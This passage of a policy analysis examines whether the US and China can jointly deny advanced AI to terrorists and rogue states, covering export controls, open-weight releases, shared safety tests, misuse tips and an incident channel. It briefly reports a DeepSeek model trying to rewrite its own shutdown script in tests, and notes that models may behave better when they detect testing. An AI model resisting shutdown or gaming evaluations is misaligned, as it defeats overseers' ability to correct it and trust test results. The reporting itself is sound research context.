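Chinese officials reject Washington's stated reason for these measures. In June commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion" and said Washington was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*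 (2026).

These officials were talking about chips, but Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, is similarly suspicious of the AI talks. Chen thinks the United States is using them to promote global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, and expected the talks to produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chinese scholars in the unofficial talks are more open to cooperation, although Qi and Zheng both reject broad restrictions on the technology. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that an incident alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to recognize shared vulnerabilities.

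The objection that Washington uses terrorism as an excuse to contain China is weak when applied to the existing controls, because Washington openly says that it wants to stay ahead of China. The objection is stronger against new joint rules, which could slow China down with its own consent. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official could reasonably see such agreements as a way to contain China.

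Some American AI safety measures also serve to protect the country's lead over its rivals. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that certain safeguards on its models protect the American lead in chips, for example by stopping adversaries from using Claude to optimize their own chips. If Washington asked Beijing to adopt common safeguards, Beijing would want to know whether Washington meant safeguards like these or ones that block help with biological weapons.

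Beijing could judge a proposal by how much it would disadvantage China if no terrorist ever tried to use AI. Training models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons would barely disadvantage China, but tracking every advanced chip, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would also help Washington enforce its export controls against China.

### What Americans fear from joint work

American critics worry that joint work would leak methods or reward theft. To measure a model's hacking skills, testers need difficult tasks and ways of getting the model to perform at its best. A developer could use both to improve a weaker model. And if Washington holds friendly talks while Chinese companies copy American models, those companies may conclude that they can keep copying without serious consequences. Senator Blumenthal doubts the dialogue for similar reasons.

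Distillation also affects nonproliferation directly. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so any ability it copied from a closed American model would become available to anyone. Fable's safeguards limit this, because a distiller cannot copy answers that the safeguards block. But a distiller can still copy Fable's general coding skill, which is a large part of what makes a model good at hacking.

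Both criminals and Chinese developers could use the transfer stations. Closing them would serve both governments' interest in denying AI to criminals, but it would also cut Chinese companies off from American models, so Beijing might see even this measure as aimed at China.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials think the talks would benefit Washington by offering insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. American agencies can already download and test many Chinese models, so the most useful information would probably concern unreleased ones and how Beijing supervises the companies that make them. Chinese officials are presumably wary of revealing this.

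### Keeping safety talks separate from export controls

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the safety talks. Experts would share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither government would have to give anything in return. Each government would choose its own precautions for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose using the talks to limit Chinese capabilities, which partly answers the objection that the talks are a way to contain China.

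McGuire is more hawkish but reaches a similar position. He wants tighter export controls, but thinks they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He also wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue. Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, who would not negotiate at all, he would negotiate limits on both countries' AI.

The two governments have tried to keep at least chip controls separate from their cooperation on AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the May summit that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. In September he said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later the two governments agreed on the incident channel.

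Beijing has since protested new restrictions but continued talks. In October its commerce ministry condemned the American measures but also urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi still met two days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

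China has tolerated keeping export controls separate from the dialogue without fully accepting it. The ministry said that the November rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, which suggests that Beijing sees the controls and the dialogue as parts of one relationship. Separation also suits Washington better than Beijing, because it keeps what China most wants out of the talks.

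How much American efforts to deny AI to China hinder cooperation depends on the third party. Neither government needs an incentive to keep AI from the Islamic State, but China would want a concession for denying it to Iran or North Korea. Washington once offered reactors and satellites in exchange for such promises, and the obvious equivalent now would be better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for limits on Chinese open-source models, and Washington may well think that such a trade would strengthen China's AI too much. But if it withholds chips, it has much less to offer China for cooperation on rogue states.

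### The CoCom precedent

The Cold War is one test of whether separation can last. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members needed one another's consent to sell the bloc any of the weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods on its lists. CoCom also restricted sales to China, and for several years in the 1950s those restrictions were tighter than the ones on the Soviet Union.

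CoCom lasted until 1994, throughout the period of US–Soviet cooperation against proliferation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington stopped approving most exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. The regular consultations on nonproliferation began less than three years later.

Theft did not prevent cooperation either. In 1981 France gave the United States documents from a Soviet intelligence officer that revealed a huge Soviet program to collect Western technology, much of it by spying. American officials responded with tighter controls and, reportedly, by feeding the Soviets faulty designs. They still started the nonproliferation consultations with the Soviets in 1982. A government can evidently work with a rival against third parties while denying it technology and knowing that the rival is stealing it.

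But the parallel fails in an important way. CoCom mainly denied Moscow goods such as computers and machine tools, while the cooperation concerned nuclear weapons, which Moscow already had. With AI, Washington denies China the same chips and models that the two countries would be trying to keep from others. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) use the nuclear precedent to argue that the two countries can compete and cooperate at once, but concede that capability and safety are "deeply intertwined" in AI.

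China's models are only months behind the best American ones, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb at all in 1946. But once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, a somewhat better American bomb did not take away that ability. AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough capability that a rival's lead matters little, so China may fear that any limit it accepts today will keep it permanently in second place.

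China can also retaliate in ways that the Soviet Union could not. The Soviet economy was largely cut off from the West, whereas American manufacturers depend on China for rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, then suspended some of the controls under the trade truce. A dispute over chips can therefore spread quickly to the rest of the relationship.

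The same people are also handling both the restrictions on China's access to AI and the AI talks with China. Potter and Bidgood credit the Cold War cooperation partly to agencies whose main job was nonproliferation. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks. His dual role could help him avoid badly timed surprises, but it makes persuading Beijing that the restrictions and the talks are separate harder.

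### Including China in defensive uses

In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington consider relaxing its denial of AI to China by bringing the country under a "protective umbrella for defensive uses" of powerful models. Chinese defenders might then get help finding flaws in their power grids or telecom networks, which would ease the Chinese worries about Mythos that Lee described.

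This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology, and it would make cooperation more valuable to China. But it would also treat China like one of the treaty's non-nuclear states, a status Beijing would hardly accept.

The American objection is more serious, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. CSIS cites strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have entered American energy, water and communications networks. Triolo himself has called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

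The United States could share software fixes with China instead of AI models. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay for fixing flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese networks use much of the same software, so the fixes would make them safer even if China had no access to Mythos and the two governments had no agreement. This would do little for software that only Chinese organizations use, because American defenders rarely get to examine it.

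## Whether two governments can control the supply of advanced AI

If Washington and Beijing put these disputes aside and agreed to keep advanced AI from terrorists, or even from North Korea, they would still have to control the supply. The superpowers could slow other countries' nuclear programs for years because few countries could make the material for a bomb. AI has a similar bottleneck while a company is training a model, but it nearly disappears once the company publishes the model's weights.

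### Control points for nuclear weapons and AI

| Control point | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A few servers, or rented time on them |
| Cost of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each new model needs another training run | The cost of a download |
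| Visibility | Large plants, though some stayed hidden | Large data centers | Almost none |
| Suppliers | A few dozen governments | A few chipmakers and some dozens of developers | Anyone with a copy |
| Civilian use | Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material | The same chips serve both purposes | The same model serves both purposes |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons at the training stage, which depends on equipment that few suppliers make. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that wanted thousands of advanced chips would have to buy them from this supply chain or buy less advanced ones from China. North Korea could turn to Chinese companies if only Washington refused to sell, but it could hardly train a frontier model if Beijing refused too.

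Chips are still much more common than plutonium. Companies sell millions of AI chips a year, and smugglers have got some past American controls. Developers also keep learning to train models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a country would need an eighth as much after two years, so a limit on chips gets weaker even if nobody smuggles any.

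The biggest difference between AI models and plutonium is that models are easy to copy, whereas the plutonium in one bomb cannot be used in a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy it any number of times, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

Large training runs are fairly easy to spot because they need so much equipment and electricity. Satellites can photograph the data center and the power company can measure its electricity use, but neither method reveals what the chips are computing. A rival government could estimate how large a model a country is able to train, but it would need the developer's records to learn what the model can do.

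Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most terrorist groups could not afford to buy that hardware, but they could rent it by the hour. AISI's simulated network attacks with open models cost less than $50 each.

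Having few suppliers makes AI easier to control. Nearly every developer at or near the frontier answers to one of two governments, and both can act quickly. In June, an American order restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreigners, including those living in the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means.

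Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and bomb material about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure the difference. They have no similar test to tell whether an AI model's hacking skills will be used for defense or theft, because defenders and thieves want the same skills.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

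To release an open-weight model, a developer uploads the weights to a public website such as Hugging Face, with a license that sets terms for their use. DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT license, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), while TechInformed reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own license. A license may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but a criminal can ignore it. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer deletes the original file, and they don't have to install a safeguard the developer later repairs.

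Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how little a foreign government can do about a release. On July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their hacking tests. But the US and UK governments had no authority over Moonshot, and the Chinese government, which did, let the release go ahead.

### Chinese policy on open weights

Beijing has good reasons to allow open releases. Webster explains that open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American rivals. They also help start-ups attract money and talent. Because Chinese companies are short of chips, they struggle to serve many users while training their next models, but publishing the weights lets users supply their own computing power.

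At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to accept the risks. Webster disagrees, because the phrase comes from a 2017 plan written before modern language models, and Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Fear of dissidents probably would not change its policy, since the government watches the Chinese internet closely and models come with some political discipline built in. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change it. If so, Beijing would restrict open models because of much the same danger that worries Washington.

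Before Xi spoke, Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Analysts told the South China Morning Post that a change in the rules might be close (Shen, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026).

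On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites and apps or technology that is already public. Exports of open-source technology would go through a simplified licensing process.

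The draft would let Beijing review some open releases in advance, but an export license is awkward for this purpose. Officials normally grant one for a particular buyer or country, whereas a license to publish a model's weights would make them available to everyone, including Iran and the Islamic State. Officials would therefore have to base their decision on the model rather than on who receives it.

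Other parts of the draft protect Chinese secrets. They would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These bans would do little to stop a criminal who downloads an ordinary commercial model. According to a Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the proposal is a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the ministry was still taking comments.

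DeepSeek has gone further on its own, publishing a policy on December 3 that requires one approval to run a model on the company's servers and a separate one to release its weights, ChinaTechNews reported. About a week earlier, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the company's filters and in 12 percent with them. Downloaded weights do not include the filters, so the results support judging the two kinds of release separately.

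Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the strongest one that people can already download and with leading closed models. The comparison with downloadable models makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. In the supplier model, *p* is already high in that case. But if every developer reasons this way, each release raises the level of danger against which the next is judged, and a series of small, defensible steps could put a very dangerous model on the internet.

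### American policy on open weights

American policy also favors open models. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote export rules for the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American technology and values.

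In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of some closed frontier models for hacking risks. The review reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, but one could argue for reviewing the strongest closed models first because they are more dangerous.

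Washington has not banned Chinese open-weight models either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes an approach based on procurement bans, defenses against distillation and support for American open models. A ban on federal purchases keeps Chinese models out of government offices, but it does not stop a gang in another country from downloading them.

The two governments therefore have similar policies for similar reasons, and each fears losing users to the other's models. A joint limit could ease that fear because neither would have to give up the market alone, though China would still lose more.

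### How far open models trail the frontier

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months in general capability. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Both figures are averages, and the difference between them is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

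The lag seems longer for hacking, though it depends on the test. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and by nearly seven months on long simulated attacks. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

The best open-weight model changes quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model when it came out. A month later, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The simulated networks in these studies have no active defenders, so the results apply more to small, badly protected organizations than to large banks.

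Much less is known about biology. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on questions about biology and chemistry. It estimated that open models generally lag leading ones by four to eight months. If the same lag applies to biology, open models reached that level by about August 2026. This is an inference, and AISI warns that its later cyber results cannot be extended to other subjects. A model may also answer questions well without helping a novice much in a laboratory, where growing a pathogen takes equipment and practice.

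### Evidence of misuse

The best evidence that attackers use open models comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On November 24 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used software built to test an organization's own defenses, especially a program called Artex, which was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of such software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

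The resellers matter because they sell access to hosted models, including closed ones. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved each kind of model, so its account doesn't show that a halt to open releases would have prevented the rise. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The tools have instead let these attackers work faster and on a larger scale for less money.

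The rise is also recent. By September companies had issued record numbers of security patches, but observers had seen no comparable increase in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3 experts still had not observed exploitation rising in line with the number of flaws that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The November 24 account may reflect new incidents or better reporting of earlier ones. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most threat groups would almost certainly adapt commercial and open-source models.

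Closed models can also be misused. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones it had enough detail about. Between them, the account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to doing the final damage.

Nobody can make a similar count for downloaded models, so the number cannot show whether attackers prefer closed ones. None of this evidence shows a terrorist group carrying out a major attack with an open model. The documented users are mostly criminals and people linked to governments.

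### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Supporters of restriction point out that a mistaken release is permanent. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defenses. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, but a defender's AI agent might shut down the system it is supposed to protect.

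Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too, as Hugging Face did during the July intrusion. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. The American company Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Specialized defensive models like these may be less risky to publish than general ones.

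Approved access to closed models, as in Project Glasswing, would meet some of this need, at least for a large bank. A small hospital in a poor country is less likely to get approval and may not be able to afford access.

Chinese experts such as Qi stress that downloadable models give poorer countries access to AI, and Anthropic's shutdown in June strengthened that argument. Customers worldwide lost Fable because of an order from a government they had no say in. A university in Kenya that runs a downloaded model does not face that risk. The Straits Times column makes a similar point about Beijing, which could cut off the new Chinese releases that many start-ups and research institutions abroad now depend on, though they would keep the models they have already downloaded.

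Both sides have a good case, and they are often talking about different models. Most open models help students and businesses and add little to what an attacker can already do, so restricting them would cause a lot of harm for little gain. The case for restriction is strong for the few most capable models that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. Any rule would have to identify those models before release and say when the delay in releasing them ends, or poorer countries could reasonably see it as a permanent ban.

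### What joint control could achieve

A joint limit on open releases would delay attackers more than either country could alone. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model in early December was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. Withholding only American weights would therefore not have delayed attackers, and withholding only Chinese weights would have delayed them by at most 84 days. If developers in both countries had withheld their weights, the delay would have lasted until someone stole a closed model or a developer elsewhere caught up, such as France's Mistral, which already publishes capable models.

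| Capability | Against terrorists and criminals | Against rogue states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a frontier model | Lasting denial; few groups could attempt it anyway | Delay, perhaps of years, if China also withholds chips and computing power |
| Hacking skills in published models | Neither denial nor delay | Neither denial nor delay |
| Hacking skills found only in closed models | Delay of months, perhaps longer | Shorter delay, since a state may steal the weights |
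| Help with biological weapons | Delay; lasting denial only through control of laboratory materials | Less effect; state laboratories need less help |

Permanently denying a third party the dangerous uses of advanced AI looks realistic only where those uses require something physical. A terrorist group will not build a frontier data center in secret, and a model's advice about a pathogen is of little use without the biological materials. Controls on those materials could outlast any control on the model. North Korea is a harder case because it has a government's money and a skilled hacking service, and because neighboring China may not want to refuse it chips. China's help is less certain on chips than on any other control.

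Against hacking, joint control can offer at most a delay, and its value depends on how defenders use it. Software companies are using the time to fix flaws. Linux's developers alone fixed more than a thousand in one month this fall, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many of the weaknesses that attackers now exploit with AI have been known for years.

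## Measures the two countries could take, and how each would work

In January 2026 Chan proposed three measures that could help even if the two governments cannot stop dangerous models from spreading. Common safeguards could make the models on their companies' servers harder to misuse. Sharing information about misuse could help both governments find the people who try, and an emergency line could keep an outsider's attack from starting a conflict between the two countries. Chan had terrorists and criminals in mind. The measures would do less against North Korea or Iran, because those governments need less help from a chatbot and China has reasons to protect them.

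### Common tests and safeguards

An attacker who can use both countries' models needs only one that will help. Suppose American models refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests and Chinese models refuse 60 of them. Someone who tries both gets at least 40 answers. That would still be true if American developers raised their figure to 99, but if Chinese developers raised theirs to 95 instead, the number would fall to between 5 and 10.

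These figures are invented, but the gap seems to be real. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The US government therefore has a selfish reason to help Chinese developers improve their safeguards.

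Each government would first share a list of tasks that no model should help with and what it has learned from testing for them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes starting with the testing, because neither country has settled on methods and models keep changing after their release. Experts could compare how they organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Each government would then have its own companies' models tested before release and ask for fixes if a model answered too many dangerous questions. Beijing could add this testing to its 2023 rules on generative AI, while Washington would probably have to rely on its voluntary reviews.

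The two sides would first have to agree on which AI answers count as dangerous, since their tests for chemical risks have measured different things. Their methods may be converging. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's.

Biology and chemistry are easier to agree on, since few people have a good reason to ask how to spread a pathogen. In hacking, defenders and criminals make the same requests, so the two governments could probably agree only on extreme cases, such as requests to shut down a named hospital's network.

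American critics of joint work reasonably worry about leaks, because a test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Singer would not share the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialized knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. The governments could share descriptions of their tests and the scores, but not the questions.

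Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because each government could put its own secret questions to the other's released models. One hundred good questions would be enough to show that a developer had greatly understated how often its model answers dangerous requests. Suppose a developer says that its model answers only 1 in 100 such requests. If that is true, the chance that the model will answer five or more of the 100 test questions is about 0.3 percent. If it really answers 1 in 10, the chance is about 98 percent.

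Testing the other country's models would be easier for the United States than for China. American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers would need accounts with American companies, and Anthropic does not offer its services in China. China could reasonably ask for test accounts in return.

Common safeguards would fail against anyone who downloads a model and removes them. They could also fail on hosted models if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested this problem as a subject for technical exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A developer in a third country could also offer a model with weaker safeguards.

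This is the only one of Chan's measures that would restrict rogue states without requiring China to name them. A model that refuses to help make nerve gas would refuse a North Korean chemist as well as a terrorist. But China could still give a friendly government a version without safeguards, and testing the public version would not reveal that it had.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. It gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters the right code, to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. RAND explains that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made this possible. The United States did not share the technology with China or Pakistan. RAND thinks circumstances mostly favored sharing with them too, but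 the lack of earlier contact was an obstacle.

American officials also worried that with better control over its weapons, Pakistan might feel safe keeping them closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. More reliable AI could similarly encourage the Chinese military to use it in more places.

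RAND's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American law and policy limited what Washington could give it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did start exchanges on nuclear security in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The dispute over distillation could do similar damage to contact between experts now.

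The locks also didn't make bombs more powerful, whereas AI safety techniques often make models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can teach it to refuse a terrorist, but it can also make the model more useful or teach it Communist Party ideology. RAND adds that research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable. It therefore considers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, safer for cooperation. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it.

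### Sharing information about misusers

Developers regularly ban people who use their models for crime. But a hacker banned by an American company can open an account with a Chinese one the same day, and the Chinese company has no reason to be suspicious. Chan's second measure is meant to close this gap.

The two governments could share information about people who try to use AI to plan attacks. For example, an American company might catch a user planning an attack on hospitals. It would give the American government the user's payment details and internet addresses, with a description of the requests. Officials would remove anything secret or irrelevant and send the rest to the Chinese government, which would pass it to Chinese developers. The developers would search their own records, close any matching accounts and report what they found. If the user was in China, the police there could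 make an arrest. China would send information to the United States in the same way.

Deciding how much to share is difficult. Chan's January list of information to share included the individuals or groups who might be behind an attempt. Hass and Chan's list in May was more cautious, including only "categories of threat actors" and examples of prompts, outputs and patterns of behavior. Sharing categories would help developers improve their filters without exposing anyone to a foreign police force, but it would not help a Chinese company recognize a particular hacker whom an American company had just banned.

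Sharing suspects' names is also the step where the two governments' disagreements would do the most harm. Beijing could report a Uyghur activist as a terrorist, and Washington could send the names of hackers who turn out to work for China's security services. Each tip would also reveal something about how a company detects misuse, which a government that employs hackers could use to help them avoid detection. The governments could reduce these risks by listing in advance which crimes are eligible, such as attacks on hospitals and attempts to make biological weapons, and by letting each other refuse any request without giving a reason.

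Neither country could see everything the other did with its tips, but each could count the replies it received and check whether the servers it had reported went offline. If the other country repeatedly failed to reply, that would be informative, especially when the suspects had ties to its government.

Information sharing would do little to stop rogue states, because China is unlikely to tell the United States, for example, that an Iranian engineer is using a Chinese model to design drones. It also would not help against attackers who run a downloaded model themselves.

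### The record of police cooperation

The two countries have tried this kind of cooperation on cybercrime. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests. Officials met three times by the end of 2016 and wrote guidelines for the requests. The Trump administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue that met once, in October 2017. A year later, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise about trade secrets.

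Cooperation on fentanyl has produced more, but with long interruptions. In May 2019 China began controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so that chemists could no longer stay within the law by slightly altering the molecule. That November a court in Hebei province sentenced nine people for smuggling fentanyl to the United States, in a case that began with an American tip. Direct shipments from China fell sharply, but Chinese companies kept selling ingredients to Mexican cartels, which made the drug themselves.

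Political disputes then disrupted counternarcotics cooperation. In 2020 the United States put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, and China complained that this damaged work on drugs. In August 2022 China suspended the cooperation to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China resumed it in November 2023, and the United States took the institute off the blacklist.

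Recent progress has been modest. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found no notable news on fentanyl from the May summit except a White House statement that it wanted to build on earlier progress. By September, China had placed controls on two more fentanyl ingredients. Xi said in Shenzhen that work on drugs and online fraud could go further "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua. Given what happened in 2022, Washington could read this as a reminder that China's help is conditional.

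This record suggests that American tips can lead to Chinese arrests when the crime is specific and Beijing wants to show goodwill. It also suggests that Beijing would stop sharing information about AI misuse during a crisis over Taiwan, when false accusations would be most dangerous. The Hebei case also took more than two years from the tip to the sentences, while a banned hacker can be back at work within an hour. Direct contact between the companies' security teams would be faster, if both governments allowed it.

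### What is unsettled about the incident channel

Of Chan's measures, the closest to being in place is the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on in September. Bessent has described it as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or how either side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

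The leaders do not seem to have resolved this in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that both thought some guardrails on AI were good, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that level was, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper story based on Reuters.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same questions about nuclear incidents and answered them over sixteen years.

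| Arrangement | What it covers | What each side does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents | An unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war; unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Notifies the other immediately; tries to make its own weapon harmless |
| 1985 understanding on terrorist incidents | Nuclear incidents caused by terrorists or other unauthorized groups | Notifies and consults the other, as under the 1971 agreement |
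| 1987 agreement on risk reduction centers | Events listed in advance, such as missile launches | Sends standard messages through a center that is always staffed |

The 1971 agreement based its threshold for notification on the danger of war, regardless of the amount of damage or who was responsible. An AI version could cover any attack or accident involving AI that disrupts power, water, hospitals or banks and that the other government might plausibly have caused. This would exclude most fraud and ordinary hacking but include both terrorist attacks and runaway AI agents, so neither government would have to determine which had occurred before calling the other.

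In 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union clarified that their duties under their 1971 agreement also covered cases involving terrorists. The United States and China have not done this for AI. They could do it in one sentence, which would bring third parties back into an arrangement that currently does not mention them.

The risk reduction centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had promoted the idea, wanted them to help plan for nuclear terrorism as well. The two governments instead limited the centers to exchanging notices and left crises to the leaders' hotline. This limited role has helped the centers last. Their staff constantly handle routine messages, so the link between the centers is already working when something unusual happens. In November 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia used this link to warn Washington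 shortly before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

Hotlines with China have worked less well for the United States. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have to clear sensitive answers with their superiors, and they have suspected that emergency lines encourage the Americans to take risks near China's borders.

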